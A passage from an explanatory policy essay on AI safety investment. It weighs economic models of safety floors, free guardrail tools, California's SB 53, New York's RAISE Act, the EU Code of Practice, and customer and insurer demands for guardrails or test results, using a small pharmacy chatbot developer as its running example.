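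The theorem doesn't apply to a toolmaker that takes no share of the developer's revenue. Meta earns nothing from a pharmacy that downloads Llama Guard, so it has no revenue to protect by spending less on the guard when pharmacies face a floor. The danger is greater with the paid model that the chatbot runs on, because its provider might put less work into refusing requests for medical advice if it knew that every pharmacy had to filter them. A free guard would make it easier for pharmacies to fill that gap.

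### Why Tsoy finds no backfiring

Tsoy also studies a floor on downstream firms and finds that it never lowers the provider's investment or the total. In the model, each firm adds its own safety data to whatever the provider has supplied, up to a target. In the earlier example, the firm has a target of 1,000 points and the provider's data are worth 300 to it. A floor of 800 changes nothing, since the firm already reaches 1,000. With a floor of 1,500, the firm would raise its own contribution from 700 to 1,200 if the provider's stayed the same, but the provider may also contribute more.

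Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues using a simpler cost curve and not directly modelling competition between firms or bargaining between companies. The timing of the bargain seems especially important. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies settle their revenue shares before the provider does any safety work. Once the floor fixes final safety at 0.49, the provider gets the same revenue whether it contributed 0.2 or nothing. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests first and negotiates its fee afterwards, so it can charge for the work it has saved its customers.

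Suppose Tsoy's provider serves ten firms, has as much bargaining power as they do and charges by subscription. If it adds data worth 100 points to each firm, each saves the cost of 100 points and gives up half of that saving in a higher fee. In total, the provider collects the cost of 500 points. A floor that requires more work from firms increases the amount of work the provider can save them, so the provider has no reason to cut back.

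Neither arrangement fits the pharmacy well. A large bank might negotiate with a model provider, but a company of fifteen people usually pays the listed price. The provider also sells the same model to many customers who face no floor, so it probably wouldn't weaken the model for all of them because of a rule about pharmacies. A floor seems more likely to backfire when a provider builds a special version for one regulated industry and has already agreed on its share of the revenue.

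Requiring the provider in Tsoy's model to invest a minimum amount can crowd out firms' work without making their products safer. As long as a firm is still adding its own data, it reduces that contribution by as much as the provider's extra data are worth to it. Tsoy's finding that such a rule never lowers total investment holds here, but the rule only shifts work from the firms to the provider.

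Tsoy warns that strict rules reduce profits and may slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, with audits and fines large enough that nobody cheats.

### Who the state laws cover

Neither California's nor New York's new AI law sets minimum requirements for the pharmacy. California's SB 53 covers developers of the largest models. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by its developer. A company counts as a frontier developer only if it has used that much computing itself or intends to. If the pharmacy uses 10²² operations to fine-tune a very large model that someone else trained, it has used one ten-thousandth of that amount, so on a plain reading the law doesn't cover it.

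Under SB 53, a frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish a transparency report for each model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists the contents, which include the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe any role outside evaluators played. A smaller developer could therefore supply the basic items without reporting any safety tests.

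The catastrophic risks the law covers are also far from what a free guard usually filters. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that gives one customer the wrong dose would not come near that threshold, and installing Llama Guard would do little to show that a developer had assessed a catastrophic risk.

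Earlier drafts required independent audits from 2030 and set the revenue threshold at $100 million. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators dropped the audit requirement and raised the threshold to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns. An auditor could have asked which safety work a company had done itself and which it had borrowed. The thresholds may change again. The Department of Technology must review the definitions by January 2027 and every year after that, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

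New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). It originally defined a large frontier developer by computing power. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that an amendment adopted California's revenue threshold instead, so a company that trains a very large model but earns less than $500 million avoids the additional duties. Both states' laws could face a federal challenge. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes them as possible prime targets of President Trump's executive order against state AI laws that federal agencies consider too burdensome.

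These rules could still affect smaller developers, because a published report is another kind of free help from upstream developers. If a model's report lists medical advice as a restricted use, the pharmacy may learn to keep its chatbot off the subject. But it may also see a large company's long risk assessment and assume that somebody has tested for errors about medicines.

Developers below the thresholds also remain liable under ordinary law if their products injure people. Tsoy treats higher fines for accidents as an indirect way to raise a firm's target. Under this kind of rule, installing a borrowed tool helps the developer only to the extent that it prevents accidents, so the developer has a reason to find out how well it works.

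### Borrowed evaluations in Europe

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI deals more directly with borrowed evidence. Its safety and security chapter applies to providers of the most capable models, which the EU's AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. A provider may do less evaluation of a new model if, for a given risk, the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, the provider can skip independent outside evaluation of that risk.

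The provider has to meet several conditions first. The reference model must either have been on the market before the code came out or have passed the full risk assessment. The provider must know enough about that model's design, abilities and safeguards to make the comparison. It must also run lighter benchmarks showing that the new model is no more capable in the relevant ways, and have no reason to expect new dangers from differences between the two.

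The code therefore lets a provider borrow a conclusion but requires it to check whether the conclusion applies. This requirement is easiest to meet for a company with several models of its own, because the code assumes that the company knows them well enough. A start-up relying on a rival's evaluation would need details that rivals rarely share.

Companies that modify someone else's model usually have few duties under this part of EU law. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company as the provider of a new general-purpose model if its modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For an original trained with 10²⁵ operations, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. A company that exceeds the threshold takes on duties only for its modification, so it can leave documentation of the original model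 to that model's provider.

The AI Act places more duties on deployers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A chatbot that answers questions about parcels would probably not count as high-risk. Once the high-risk provisions apply, deployers must monitor the system, keep its logs and assign trained people to oversee it. A free tool can make this work easier by recording logs or flagging odd results, but the deployer must still provide the people.

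### What customers, insurers and licences ask for

For most smaller developers, then, the minimum safety requirement that matters may come from a business customer. For example, a chain of clinics that wants to link its website to the pharmacy's chatbot could ask whether the pharmacy uses a guardrail, or for the results of the pharmacy's tests of the chatbot on its own medicines, including the failures it found and how it fixed them.

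The pharmacy can answer the first question truthfully by installing a free guard in an afternoon. On that question, the customer gives it no more credit for spending 30 hours a month checking answers about medicines than it gives a rival that has never checked its answers. Those hours do count toward the second question. A free scanner may save the pharmacy some time running the tests, but someone still has to write questions about cough syrups and correct the wrong answers.

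The adapted model shows how three customers' requirements differ for a developer with a tool worth 0.5. The first accepts any developer that uses the tool, the second requires a final safety level of 1.2, and the third requires 0.8 from the developer's own work.

| Customer's requirement | Own work | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Own work if the tool improves to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A guardrail | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
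| A safety level of 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Own work of 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.66 | 0.8 |

The third requirement prevents crowding out, but it can waste money. If the tool became so good that the developer's tests no longer found anything, the customer would still pay for those tests through a higher price. Requiring a level of safety instead avoids this, if somebody can measure that level. Customers who can't measure it may settle for asking about the guardrail, because the answer is easy to check.

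Cyber insurers have run into this problem. Their application forms often ask whether a company uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, told the insurer Travelers that it did. After a ransomware attack, Travelers concluded that the company had used it for its firewall but not for its servers, and sued in 2022 to cancel the policy. The two sides later agreed to cancel it. An AI developer could likewise answer yes to a question about guardrails when its guardrails cover only English, or check customers' questions but not the chatbot's replies.

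At least one large supplier has required both a guardrail and tests. In late 2023, Microsoft extended its promise to defend customers against copyright claims over AI output to companies building products on its Azure OpenAI Service. To qualify, these companies had to switch on certain filters and instruct the model not to infringe copyright. They also had to test their own products for copied material and keep a report of the results, which Microsoft could request if someone made a claim. The filters took little effort because Microsoft supplied them, but the report required work on the finished product. A company that skipped the tests might not have learned that it had lost this protection until it faced a claim. A supplier could set the same conditions for protection against claims over other kinds of harm.

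The licences of free safety tools require much less. The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, which cover most of the tools described earlier, don't require a developer to test its product before launch. They also offer no warranty, so a pharmacy whose guard fails would find it hard to pass the blame to the toolmaker. This gives a well-informed pharmacy some reason to test the guard itself.

There doesn't seem to be a published count of how many customers or insurers ask for a guardrail and how many ask for test results. Far more agents in the AI Agent Index had documented compliance standards than published safety results, which hints that companies produce the documents business customers regularly request. If more customers asked for tests of what an agent does, more developers would probably run them, though they might not publish the results.

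A developer can answer a request for test results with a generic scan that doesn't mention its product, or with a perfect score based on a single reply. Small companies may also struggle if ten customers each want different tests, because preparing them costs about as much for a company of fifteen people as for one of fifteen thousand.

Customers can also discourage testing by how they react to the results. If the clinics reject any supplier that reports a failure, the pharmacy will do better with a short, easy test than with a thorough one. The clinics could avoid this by giving credit for failures that the pharmacy found and fixed, and by adding twenty questions of their own that the pharmacy hasn't seen.
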